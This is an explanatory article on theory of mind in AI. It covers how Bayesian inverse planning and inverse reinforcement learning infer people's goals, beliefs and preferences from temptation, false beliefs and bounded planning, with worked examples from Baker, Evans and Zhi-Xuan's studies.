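# Theory of Mind in AI: Inferring Beliefs and Intentions from Irrational Human Behaviour

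## What does it mean for a machine to infer beliefs and intentions from behaviour?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to explain their behaviour. For example, a neighbour who sees a man patting his pockets at a locked front door concludes that he wants to get in and mistakenly believed he had his key. Researchers in computer science and psychology have written programs that draw such conclusions from a record of what someone did. These programs need an account of how desires and beliefs lead to actions. The account has to allow for mistakes, because people forget, give in to temptation and plan badly. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which mistakes to allow.

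The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor facing problems, to test whether the animal would infer what the actor wanted. They called this kind of inference a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because it can be used to predict what others will do.

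The classic test of theory of mind in children checks whether they understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Sally leaves an object in one place and goes out, and Anne moves it while she is away. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who points to the new place is reporting what they know themselves instead of what Sally believes. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* (Langley et al., 2022), a review of the human and machine literature, reports that children first grasp false beliefs at three to four years old and have a stable grasp of them at five to six.

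Children can make sense of actions that go wrong much earlier than that. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult was having trouble. For example, he dropped a marker and could not reach it, bumped into closed cabinet doors with his hands full of magazines, or groped through a small hole for a spoon, unaware of a flap in the side of the box. Each situation had a control version that looked similar but in which he had no problem. In one, he threw the marker down on purpose. In six of the ten tasks, infants took the helpful action significantly more often in the problem version, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. In 84% of cases they acted within the first ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or said anything.

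The marker ends up on the floor in both versions, so the infants could not have used the outcome alone to decide when to fetch it. They had to infer the goal from an action that failed to achieve it. The four tasks that showed no effect are harder to interpret, because helping requires a motive as well as an understanding of the goal, and an infant who doesn't help may lack either.

### The parts of a decision

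A program can do something similar only if the situation is written in a form it can handle. The *agent* is the person, real or simulated, whose behaviour is observed. The *observer* is the program or human judge that infers the agent's mental states.

A *state* describes everything that matters at a given moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do to change it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses the example of golf, where the state includes the current hole, the score and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how much the agent values it, which some papers call utility. Every stroke in golf has a reward of −1, so a good player tries to take few strokes. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the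 probability of each action.

The *planner* is the procedure an agent uses to turn its reward function into a policy. Planners can be good or bad. An ideal one considers every possible sequence of moves, while a tired golfer may think only about the next shot. An observer sees only the actions that the reward function and the planner produce together.

One more quantity does most of the work in the formulas. The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s,a), counts the immediate reward plus whatever the agent can expect to collect afterwards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows, with the discount factor written here as γ:

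Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ ranges over the possible next states, V(s′) is the value of acting optimally from s′ onward, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In a maze where each step has a reward of −1 and γ = 1, Q is minus the length of the shortest route that begins with the step being evaluated.

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the state, but people often do not. A *belief* is then a probability distribution over the states that the agent cannot see. Someone on the way home may give a probability of 0.8 to "there is milk in the fridge" and 0.2 to "there is none". The person acts on this belief and walks past the shop, which is sensible even if the fridge is empty, then updates the probabilities on opening the fridge. The same scheme covers false beliefs, which are distributions that put most of their probability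 on a state that does not hold.

### Running a planner backwards

Planning goes from goals to actions. *Inverse planning* works back from observed actions to the goals and beliefs that would have produced them. The Bayesian version, which Baker and colleagues compare to vision (the eye receives an image and the brain recovers the scene behind it), starts with a prior: a probability for each goal the agent might have, before any action. The observer then takes each candidate goal in turn, runs a planner forward from it, and computes how probable the observed actions would be if that were the goal. Bayes' rule combines the two:

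P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each value by the total over all goals makes the values sum to one. The results form the *posterior*, the probabilities an observer gives to each hypothesis after seeing the evidence.

The forward step needs a rule for how agents choose. A rule on which they always take the best action would be fragile, because one stray step would bring the probability of the true goal down to zero. Most of the literature therefore assumes *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality or a softmax rule:

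P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and errors are otherwise random. The parameter β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 the agent picks actions at random, and as β grows it takes the best one nearly every time. In between, the odds of one action over another depend only on β times the difference in their values, so the agent often makes mistakes that lose little value and rarely makes ones that lose a lot.

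Take a corridor in which goal A lies three steps to the agent's right and goal B three steps to the left, with each step costing 1. If the goal is A, a step right has value −3 (that step and two more), while a step left has value −5, since the agent must then walk four steps back. If the goal is B, the values swap. With β = 1, an agent who wants A steps right with probability

e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.88

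and an agent who wants B does so with probability 0.12. Suppose the observer began with equal priors and sees one step right. The posterior for A is then 0.88. A second step right has the same gap of 2 between the alternatives, so the observer multiplies in the same factors again, and 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) gives about 0.98. Had the observer assumed a sloppier agent, with β = 0.5, the same two steps would have given 0.73 and then 0.88. How much a piece of behaviour reveals depends on how competent the observer takes the agent to be.

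If the agent then turns round and takes a step left, the posterior for A falls back to 0.88, because in this model the step can only be a slip or weak evidence for B. A person watching might well think instead that the agent has changed its mind. Baker and colleagues tested whether such extra hypotheses matter. They showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused each one partway, and asked how likely each goal was. They then measured the correlation between the average ratings and the predictions of several models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal and 0.97 for a model in which the goal may change along the way.

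A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, did almost as well, at 0.96. The two gave different results when the wall in the maze had a gap. If the dot went round the wall and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The rule doesn't take the earlier path into account, so it gave the two goals nearly equal ratings.

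Inverse planning also matched people's judgements well in two further experiments, but only with a set of candidate goals suited to each task. When 16 people judged the dot's goal at an earlier point on its path, their judgements correlated at 0.95 with the changing-goal model and at only 0.57 with the fixed-goal model. In the other experiment, 23 people saw an agent make the same detour repeatedly and predicted where it would go next time. Their predictions correlated best (0.96) with a model that allows for an intermediate goal on the way to the final one, compared with 0.54 for the changing-goal model.

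In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2.0. The fixed-goal model could account for detours only as noise, because it did not allow for changes of goal. Fitting it to the detours therefore required a lower β, which made the modelled agent more erratic.

The scheme is still in regular use. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) applies it to goals and beliefs jointly, with β set to 0.5 in advance for all four experiments rather than fitted to the participants. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot builds something with a person without knowing the person's target. A language model performs the forward step by generating plausible human actions under each candidate target, and the robot compares them with what the person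 did. *Who Knows What* (2026) lists several other such hybrids.

### Beliefs, desires and percepts together

The maze models assumed that the agent sees everything. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks serve the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but he walks past it and round a building, where he sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot. He then turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

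People who watched this judged that the student liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though there was no Mexican truck in the scene. An observer who assumed that he knew where everything was could not make sense of his walk.

To reproduce such judgements, the observer in the model has to infer several hidden things at once. For a single action the calculation is:

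Pr(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ Pr(action | updated belief, desires) × Pr(updated belief | percept, initial belief) × Pr(percept | situation) × Pr(initial belief, desires, situation)

Read from the right, the product begins with a prior over what the agent might believe and want and what state the world might be in. Next comes what the agent can see from a given spot, which the program works out from lines of sight, and then how a rational agent would revise a belief on seeing it. The leftmost factor is the noisy-rational choice of action, which now depends on the agent's belief rather than on the facts. As a result, what the program infers about desires depends on what it infers about beliefs. The detour is good evidence of a taste for Mexican food only if the student thought the Mexican truck might be there.

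In the first experiment, 16 people watched many such scenarios. They rated on a seven-point scale how much the agent liked each truck, and also rated what he had believed at the start about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three others: one in which the agent always knows the true state, one in which walking takes no effort, and a heuristic that predicts ratings directly from features of the agent's motion. The models' correlations with people's average judgements over 73 scenarios were as follows.

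| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The heuristic scored about as well as the full model on beliefs, but only with ten weights fitted to the data, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. A second experiment separated the two more clearly. In it, 176 people saw only the agent's path and had to infer the locations of three food carts that were visible to the agent but hidden from them. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, and the heuristic's at 0.61.

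These results are strong evidence of how people interpret one another, but weaker evidence that the interpretations are correct, because the agents were animations and the standard of comparison was human opinion. The experimenters also excluded five of the 78 scenarios they generated for the first experiment because the path did not fit a rational agent, so it is unclear what the model would have inferred from them. In their discussion, they raise the related concern that people may plan nearly optimally when they walk to lunch but much less so in other settings, and that observers who assume rationality there too would overestimate how rational others are.

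### Inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers came to the same problem from another direction. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward function. Rawat and Rust give the examples of training a robot to clear up a table or scramble an egg. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked instead how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They noticed that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

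Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian inverse planning as one approach under two names. That is fair mathematically, but the purposes differ. Psychologists want a model whose conclusions match those of human observers, while engineers want a reward function they can use. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

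Dynamic discrete choice, the economists' branch of this work, uses the same softmax formula but interprets it differently. It assumes that the agent makes no errors and chooses the best action given everything it knows. The choices look random because the observer can't see some of what the agent knows, such as a sore foot or a promise to a friend. Both interpretations give the same equations, and both treat whatever the reward function doesn't explain as patternless.

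### Why random noise is not enough

Human error has patterns, but most inverse reinforcement learning relies on one of three models of behaviour (optimality, Boltzmann rationality, or the related causal entropy maximisation). AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that all three amount to assuming that people are noisily optimal. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) make the same complaint about Bayesian models of theory of mind, which mostly allow for mistakes in single actions but not for mistaken plans.

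A *systematic error* is a deviation from the best action that recurs in a predictable direction. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. Suppose this person smokes on 95 days out of 100. Under noisy rationality, the odds of smoking over abstaining, 19 to 1, equal exp(β × gap in value). The gap is therefore about 2.9 divided by β, and since it is positive, the model infers that the person values smoking more than abstaining. A lower β makes the gap larger, but no positive β reverses its sign. Random noise can reduce how often someone chooses a preferred option towards an even split with its rival, but not below it, so the model always infers that people prefer whatever they do more often.

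The model correctly predicts a 95% chance that the person will smoke tomorrow, which is good enough for forecasting cigarette sales. But a program meant to act on the person's behalf would infer from the same model that the person wants cigarettes kept in the house. More data would not correct this mistake. In the corridor example, a long walk to the right soon outweighs a few false steps to the left, because random errors cancel out. The smoker's errors all point the same way, so another hundred days of observation would only increase the observer's confidence in the wrong answer. To infer that the smoker wants to quit, the observer's set of hypotheses has to include a planner whose actions can predictably go against its own preferences.

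## How can preferences be recovered from someone who is tempted or misinformed?

Evans and colleagues built a family of agents that, like the smoker, can predictably act against their own preferences, because they hold false beliefs about the world or give in to temptation. The observer has to infer what the agent wants while also working out which of these happened, if either did.

### Preferences that reverse

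They model temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1+kd) of its full value. The constant k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both offers are 30 days later, they are worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. After 30 days, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

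The reversal happens because the curve is steep at first and then almost flat. Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for every day of delay, never produces a reversal. Evans et al. give an example in their online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. With a factor of 0.95 a day, the two offers are worth about $21 and $22 a month before the smaller one is due, and $100 and $105 on the day itself. The ratio between them stays the same, so the person prefers the larger offer both times. Any smooth discount curve other than an exponential produces reversals for some choices.

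How an agent responds to a reversal depends on whether it expects one. A *naive* agent expects its future self to share its present valuations, while a *sophisticated* agent knows that its future self will discount afresh from that later point in time. For example, a naive person who wants to get up early trusts tomorrow's self to do it, while a sophisticated person puts the alarm clock on the far side of the room. The lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) trace the distinction to the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, who compare both types with a time-consistent agent whose plans never reverse.

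### From discounting to a plan

All the agents choose by the softmax rule, with one addition, a counter d for how many steps ahead of the present the agent is imagining:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(β EU(s,a,d))

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1+kd) + E[EU(s′,a′,d+1)]

C is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and U is the reward function, which Evans and colleagues call utility. β is the same noise parameter as before, though they write it as α. The last term is an average over the next state s′ and the next action a′, so the value of an action depends on what the agent expects itself to do afterwards.

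The naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they forecast their future action a′. The naive agent draws a′ from C(s′, d+1), which values future options from today's standpoint, while the sophisticated agent draws it from C(s′, 0), which values them from the standpoint of the time when it will choose. Both agents act with d = 0, so only the sophisticated agent forecasts its own behaviour correctly. When k = 0, there is no discounting and both agents become the ordinary noisily rational planner.

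An agent may also be unsure what state the world is in. It then carries a belief p(s) and updates it by Bayes' rule on each observation o:

p(s|o) ∝ p(s) p(o|s)

Suppose an agent thinks a noodle shop is open with probability 0.9, and then sees that its windows are dark. If one open shop in ten has dark windows and every closed one does, the probability that the shop is open falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10) ≈ 0.47. When the agent plans, it averages the value of each action over the states it considers possible, taking into account what it may observe on the way.

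### A doughnut shop on the way to the cafe

The paper's main example is a walk to lunch, and a simplified version shows where the inferences come from. A doughnut shop with utility 10 is 6 steps from the agent's starting point. A vegetarian cafe is 8 steps away on the same street, so the agent has to pass the shop's door to reach it. The observer wants to know the cafe's utility, V. This version sets k = 1 and leaves out noise and the effort of walking.

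At the start, the doughnuts are worth 10/(1+6) ≈ 1.43 and the cafe is worth V/(1+8). A naive agent sets out for the cafe if V/9 is larger, meaning V is above about 12.9. At the shop's door, the doughnuts have no delay and are worth the full 10, while the cafe is still two steps away and worth V/3. The agent stops for doughnuts if V is below 30.

So an observer who knows that this agent set out for the cafe, and sees it stop at the shop, learns that V is between about 12.9 and 30. If V were lower, the agent would not have set out for the cafe, and if it were higher, the agent would have walked past the shop. An observer who assumed that the agent plans without discounting would conclude from the same behaviour that V is below 10, or else attribute the stop to noise. The two observers disagree about which place the agent prefers.

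A sophisticated agent with the same utilities may behave differently if it can avoid the shop. Suppose a 10-step detour leads from the start to the cafe without passing the shop. If V is below 30, the agent foresees that on the direct route it would stop at the shop and get only doughnuts. The detour is worth V/11, which exceeds the doughnuts' value of 1.43 when V is above about 15.7.

| Cafe's utility | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
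|---|---|---|
| Below 12.9 | Sets out for the shop and eats there | Sets out for the shop and eats there |
| 12.9 to 15.7 | Sets out for the cafe, stops at the shop | Sets out for the shop and eats there |
| 15.7 to 30 | Sets out for the cafe, stops at the shop | Takes the detour and eats at the cafe |
| Above 30 | Walks past the shop to the cafe | Walks past the shop to the cafe |

The detour reveals more than the stop. A time-consistent agent would never choose it, because a shorter route leads to the same cafe. But the shop is on the way to the cafe, so an agent who stops there looks exactly like someone who wanted doughnuts all along, and the observer needs other evidence of where the agent was heading.

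Evans and colleagues supplied that evidence by adding a second, identical branch of the doughnut shop nearer to the start, where an agent who wanted doughnuts would go. In the textbook's version of the map, the nearer branch is 4 steps away in another direction, the tempting branch is 5 steps away and one step off the route, and the cafe is 7 steps away. With k and the doughnuts' utility as before, the agent passes up the nearer branch only if V/8 > 10/5, so V is above 16. It later turns aside, when the doughnuts are one step away and the cafe three, only if 10/2 > V/4, so V is below 20. The path alone is now enough to establish the range of V, which is much narrower than before.

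The full model also splits each restaurant's utility into an immediate part, for how good the food tastes, and a delayed part one step later, for how the person feels afterwards. This makes some places more tempting than others with the same total. If the doughnuts give 14 on arrival and −4 afterwards, the total is 10, but at the door the agent values them at 14 − 4/2 = 12, because it discounts the delayed part by half. An agent could then give in to doughnuts it would have resisted if the whole 10 had come at once.

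### Inferring everything together

So far the observer has known k, the type of agent and the absence of noise. In practice it knows none of these, so it treats an agent as a bundle of unknowns:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, β)

These are the agent's initial beliefs, its utilities, its type Y (time-consistent, naive or sophisticated), its discount constant and its noise level. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over whole bundles, given the actions a from time 0 to T:

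P(θ | a₀…a_T) ∝ P(a₀…a_T | θ) P(θ)

The prior P(θ) is uniform over a bounded range for each component. The program divides each continuous range into a grid of values. For every combination of values, it runs the planner and multiplies the probabilities the planner assigns to the observed actions.

The posterior covers combinations of values, so it shows which ones go together. On the single street, an agent that sets out for the cafe and stops at the shop has a V between 12.5 and 20 if k is 0.5, between 12.9 and 30 if k is 1, and between 13.1 and 50 if k is 2. A V of 25 is therefore possible only if the agent discounts strongly. If the observer later learns from other behaviour that the agent is fairly patient, it can rule out the high values of V without seeing another lunch choice.

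When the program assumed that the agent had accurate beliefs, it found two possible explanations for the path to the farther doughnut branch on the paper's map. Either the agent was naive and liked the cafe better than doughnuts, but not by too much, or its choices were very noisy. For the detour to the cafe, Evans and colleagues closed a noodle shop along the way and let the program consider that the agent might not know this. The program could then explain the detour in three ways. The agent was sophisticated, its choices were noisy, or it had wanted noodles, found the shop shut, and carried on to the cafe.

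In the posterior, this belief was correlated with a matching desire. If the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, its path was most probable when it also strongly liked noodles. If it didn't believe the shop was open, its taste for noodles didn't affect its path, so the observer learned nothing about that taste. The choice between the two doughnut branches was similarly ambiguous once the observer stopped assuming that they were equally good and that the agent knew about both. An agent that walks past the nearer branch to the farther one may have given in to temptation, may not know that the nearer one is open, or may simply like the farther one better.

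One lunch is rarely enough to choose between these explanations, but more lunches can be, because the explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who didn't know about the nearer branch should start using it once they find out, and someone who prefers the farther branch should go there even on days when it isn't on the way to anything else.

### The agent as a program

Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. Its programs can make random choices, and its built-in routines compute how probable each choice was, given some outcome. The agent consists of two short functions. The first takes a state and a delay and weights each action by the exponential of its expected utility. The second computes that expected utility by discounting the immediate reward, simulating the next state, and calling the first function to forecast the next action.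 The two call each other until the episode ends.

Adding a bias then takes only a small edit. Replacing "delay + 1" with "0" in the call that forecasts the next action turns a naive agent into a sophisticated one. The inference routine doesn't need to change, because it runs the agent like any other program, under different settings. With a conventional algorithm, a researcher might have to derive a new inversion method for each new bias. The agents were also easy to reuse, and later researchers used both the naive and sophisticated ones as simulated subjects to test whether a program can learn biases from data.

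Without shortcuts, the two functions generate a tree of possible futures that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The textbook's solution is to store the result of each call and reuse it, so that the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and steps. This is fast enough when the agent knows its surroundings. When the agent is uncertain about them, exact planning becomes intractable as the problem grows, and the observer has to repeat the planning for every combination of settings. The published examples are all small grids and choices between a few options.

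### Comparison with human judges

The agents were drawings on a map, so the researchers had no independent record of the agents' real preferences. Instead, they compared the program's inferences with people's, assuming that people are good at this kind of inference in simple, familiar scenes.

In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups judged the path that ends at the farther doughnut branch and the detour that avoids it. They knew that the agent was well informed, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested it liked the cafe best. They scored four explanations from 1 to 3, rating giving in to temptation highest for the first path and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. The lower-rated explanations included a wish for variety and a plain preference for doughnuts or for a long walk.

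People in a pilot study had most often written these four explanations unprompted, so the idea of temptation did not come from the experimenters. But the set-up had already ruled out false beliefs and established a taste for the cafe, which leaves few plausible explanations other than temptation.

In the second experiment, people saw a single path, with no earlier episodes and no assurance that the agent knew which places were open, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained the doughnut path and 40 explained the detour. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and matched each to a property of the modelled agent. For example, they translated "He did not know there was a closer location" into the agent giving a probability below 0.15 that the nearer branch was open. They translated a mistaken trip to the noodle shop into a probability above 0.85 that the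 shop was open. The other two properties were a higher utility for the farther branch and being naive or sophisticated. The researchers then computed how probable the observed path was if the agent had each property.

Few answers fell outside the categories, which is good evidence that the model contains the right kinds of explanation. The evidence that it ranks them as people do is weaker. In both conditions, people and the model agreed on which three of the four properties scored highest, which is the same as agreeing on which scored lowest. A random ranking would match people's choice of the lowest a quarter of the time in each condition.

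False beliefs and tastes scored higher than temptation in this experiment because temptation explains the path only for a narrow range of utilities, as the worked example shows. If V could be anything from 0 to 40 with equal probability, the naive explanation on the textbook's map fits only when V is between 16 and 20, a tenth of that range. Most naive agents would have gone straight to the nearer doughnuts or all the way to the cafe. A liking for the farther branch fits a much wider set of utilities, so the path supports it more strongly. The program therefore favours explanations that don't need finely balanced numbers, even though no one wrote that in as a rule.

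The third experiment tested the inference that matters most for the smoker. Fifty people saw the same agent eat doughnuts twice and take the long detour to the cafe once. When asked which it preferred, 54% said the cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and a higher one when the researchers lowered the prior probability of very noisy behaviour. A version without time inconsistency concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

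Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority agreeing with the model, but 54% is only 27 of the 50 people. They report a 95% interval of 7 percentage points either way, but 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of 50. The 95% interval is closer to 14 points either way, or roughly 40% to 68%. If all 50 had chosen by coin toss, 27 or more would have picked the cafe about one time in three.

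The result is evidence against the idea that people simply pick whatever the agent chose more often, because then almost nobody would have said the cafe. It doesn't show that people lean towards the cafe, or rule out that many of them were guessing. The closeness of 54% to 0.59 also means little, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is one observer's degree of confidence. If 50 people were each 59% confident in the cafe, all of them could have chosen it.

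### Procrastination and short-sighted plans

People depart from good planning in other ways besides temptation and false belief. A 2015 companion paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, put several of these into the same framework. According to the summary in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), the paper added agents that plan by sampling possible futures, two kinds of agent that plan "greedily" over a short horizon, and a case of procrastination. It reported that an observer who assumes optimal planning makes mistakes in these cases, that the mistakes can become arbitrarily large, and that one concise model covers all the biases.

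In the textbook's procrastination example, an agent has ten days to do a task. Doing the work has a utility of −1, the reward comes a day later, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. Suppose the agent is naive, with k = 2 and an initial reward of 4. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 ≈ 0.33. Seen from today, working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 ≈ 0.45, because the extra day's delay shrinks the unpleasantness of the work proportionally more than it shrinks the reward. The agent puts the work off, then makes the same comparison the next day and puts it off again. After eight postponements, the agent can't delay any further. The reward has fallen to 3.2, but the agent finally does the work because −1 + 3.2/3 ≈ 0.07 is still slightly better than nothing.

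Two observers watch this without knowing the reward, the noise level or k. With two days left, the observer who assumes optimal planning is nearly certain that the agent doesn't care enough about the task, and gives a probability of 0.005 that the agent will do it at the last minute. The other observer, who also considers naive discounting, gives about 0.2. This estimate is no higher because the agent may plan well but have no interest in the reward, or may discount so steeply that it won't do the task even on the last day.

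When the agent finally does the work, the first observer now concludes that the reward is far larger than the cost and that the agent behaves extremely erratically, since a reliable planner would have taken such a good option on day one. The second observer raises its estimate of the reward but barely changes its estimate of the noise in the agent's behaviour. The assumption of noisy optimality predicted the smoker's behaviour correctly, but here its predictions are wrong too.

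Short horizons produce a similar confusion. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between an option that always gives chocolate and one it has never tried. It thinks the untried option has a 0.3 probability of giving champagne, which has utility 20, and otherwise gives nothing. The agent keeps taking the chocolate.

How much the agent must like chocolate depends on how far ahead it looks. A good planner knows that if it discovers champagne, it can choose champagne every time afterwards. With two choices to make, it would decline to experiment only if chocolate were worth more than 9.2. With ten choices, that threshold rises to 16.2. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares chocolate with 0.3 × 20 = 6, however many choices remain. An observer who assumes good planning therefore infers a stronger preference for chocolate when there are more choices to make,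 while one who allows for short-sightedness can explain the same behaviour by supposing that the agent doesn't look far ahead.

The textbook also describes agents that take all future rewards into account but plan as if they will soon stop learning. Such a person, looking for dinner in a foreign city, may ignore two distant restaurants, one excellent and one terrible. The trip would be worthwhile only for someone who expected to look through the windows on arrival and pick the right one. An observer who doesn't consider this way of planning might conclude that the person dislikes walking.

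### What more data can and cannot settle

All these inferences depend on the discount curve having the right shape. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most inverse reinforcement learning still assumes exponential discounting, even though much behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. They cite the work of Evans and colleagues as one attempt to model people more realistically, but doubt that any such model will ever be free of error, except possibly in very narrow domains.

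Even with the right curve, the data may fit more than one answer. On the street with one shop and no detour, a naive agent with a cafe utility of 5 and another with a cafe utility of 25 both walk to the shop and eat there. After watching a thousand lunches from the same starting point, an observer would know only that V is below 30. Observing a different situation would help, such as one with a detour, a second branch or a starting point beyond the shop.

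Economists have stronger results for a simpler form of temptation called present bias. A present-biased agent values immediate rewards in full and applies one extra penalty to all later ones, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. If the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it correctly foresees its own bias, its choices over a limited period can narrow its two discount factors to a finite number of possible pairs, each matching exactly one utility function. The argument relies on this foresight, so it does not readily extend to agents that are naive or partly naive. For them, a unique answer has required a special three-period setting and further assumptions about what can affect the agent's choices. A more general impossibility result concerns attempts to infer preferences and errors together from behaviour alone.

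Hyperbolic discounting can also arise without impatience. Suppose a perfectly patient agent can estimate future rewards only by imagining them, and the variance of its errors rises in proportion to the delay. If it sensibly shrinks its less reliable estimates towards an average, it will behave as if it discounted rewards by 1/(1+αt), where t is the delay and α is a constant. Its preferences will reverse as a reward comes near, just as the doughnut eater's do, but it won't want to commit itself in advance and would see no point in the detour. An observer who sees only the reversal could mistake poor foresight for temptation and offer help with self-control to someone who needs better information.

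The model must also assume which of the agent's conflicting desires count as its preferences, because no amount of data could settle this. Evans and colleagues take the agent's preferences to be its undiscounted utilities, so their program can infer that someone who ate doughnuts twice out of three times prefers the cafe. This agrees with how the smoker describes the matter. But at the shop's door the agent does want the doughnut more, and calling that a mistake gives priority to what it wanted when it set out. The textbook describes this as a kind of conflict between generations of the same person. When an agent can bind itself in advance, being sophisticated benefits its present self, but its future selves would do better if it were naive.

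## How can a goal be recognised from a plan that fails?

People also fail because they act before they have thought a plan through. Someone might pull the front door shut with the key still on the kitchen table, despite wanting to come home that evening, because they did not plan that far ahead. Noisy rationality models explain this kind of mistake poorly. Leaving without the key is one of the worst available actions for a person who wants to get back in, so the model gives it a probability close to zero. An observer who relies on that model will look for another goal that makes the action sensible, such as staying away for good.

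*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models mistakes as errors in planning rather than in individual actions. The agent looks a few steps ahead, carries out its partial plan, and plans again from wherever it ends up. The observer infers these partial plans along with the goal.

### An agent that plans a little at a time

One test case is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent walks through a maze to fetch one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once, so an agent that uses a key on the wrong door may never reach its gem.

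Whenever the agent needs a plan, it draws a *search budget* η, the largest number of states it will examine before it stops thinking:

η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q)

After each state, the agent either carries on, with probability q, or loses a little patience. Once it has lost patience r times, it stops. With the values used in most experiments, r = 2 and q = 0.95, the average budget is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 states. About one search in ten stops before the agent has examined ten states, and about one in thirty reaches a hundred. The most likely budget is 18 or 19, whereas it would be zero if r were 1. A higher r therefore reflects the idea that people seldom plan very far ahead but also seldom act without any thought. The observer assumes these values in advance, though later work infers an agent's budget from its behaviour.

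To decide which states to examine, the agent uses a standard search method called A*. It scores each state s by the estimated total cost of reaching the goal g through it:

f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, and h(s,g), the *heuristic*, is a quick guess at the cost of the rest. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the choice random:

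P(expand s) ∝ exp(−f(s,g)/γ)

Here γ is the noise in the search, not the discount factor in the earlier formulas. If two states have scores of 10 and 11, an agent with γ = 0.5 picks the better one 88% of the time, and one with γ = 0.1 almost always does. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it picked, even if that path stops well short of the goal.

The worst mistakes in the maze come from the heuristic, which measures the distance to the gem without accounting for locked doors. A state just past a door scores well because it is closer to the gem, while a detour to fetch another key scores badly. A long search would show that the agent has no key for a second locked door ahead, but a short search may stop just past the first door. The agent then walks there and uses up its key.

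The agent follows its plan without replanning until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. One bad plan can therefore produce a long, purposeful walk in the wrong direction. Under noisy rationality, the same walk would require a separate mistake at every step, so its probability would shrink with each one.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

To compute the exact posterior over goals, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the plans the agent might have made at every moment, and there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), approximates the posterior with a *particle filter*, which tracks many weighted hypotheses and reweights them as each observation arrives. Each hypothesis, or particle, consists of a goal and the partial plans the agent might have made towards it so far.

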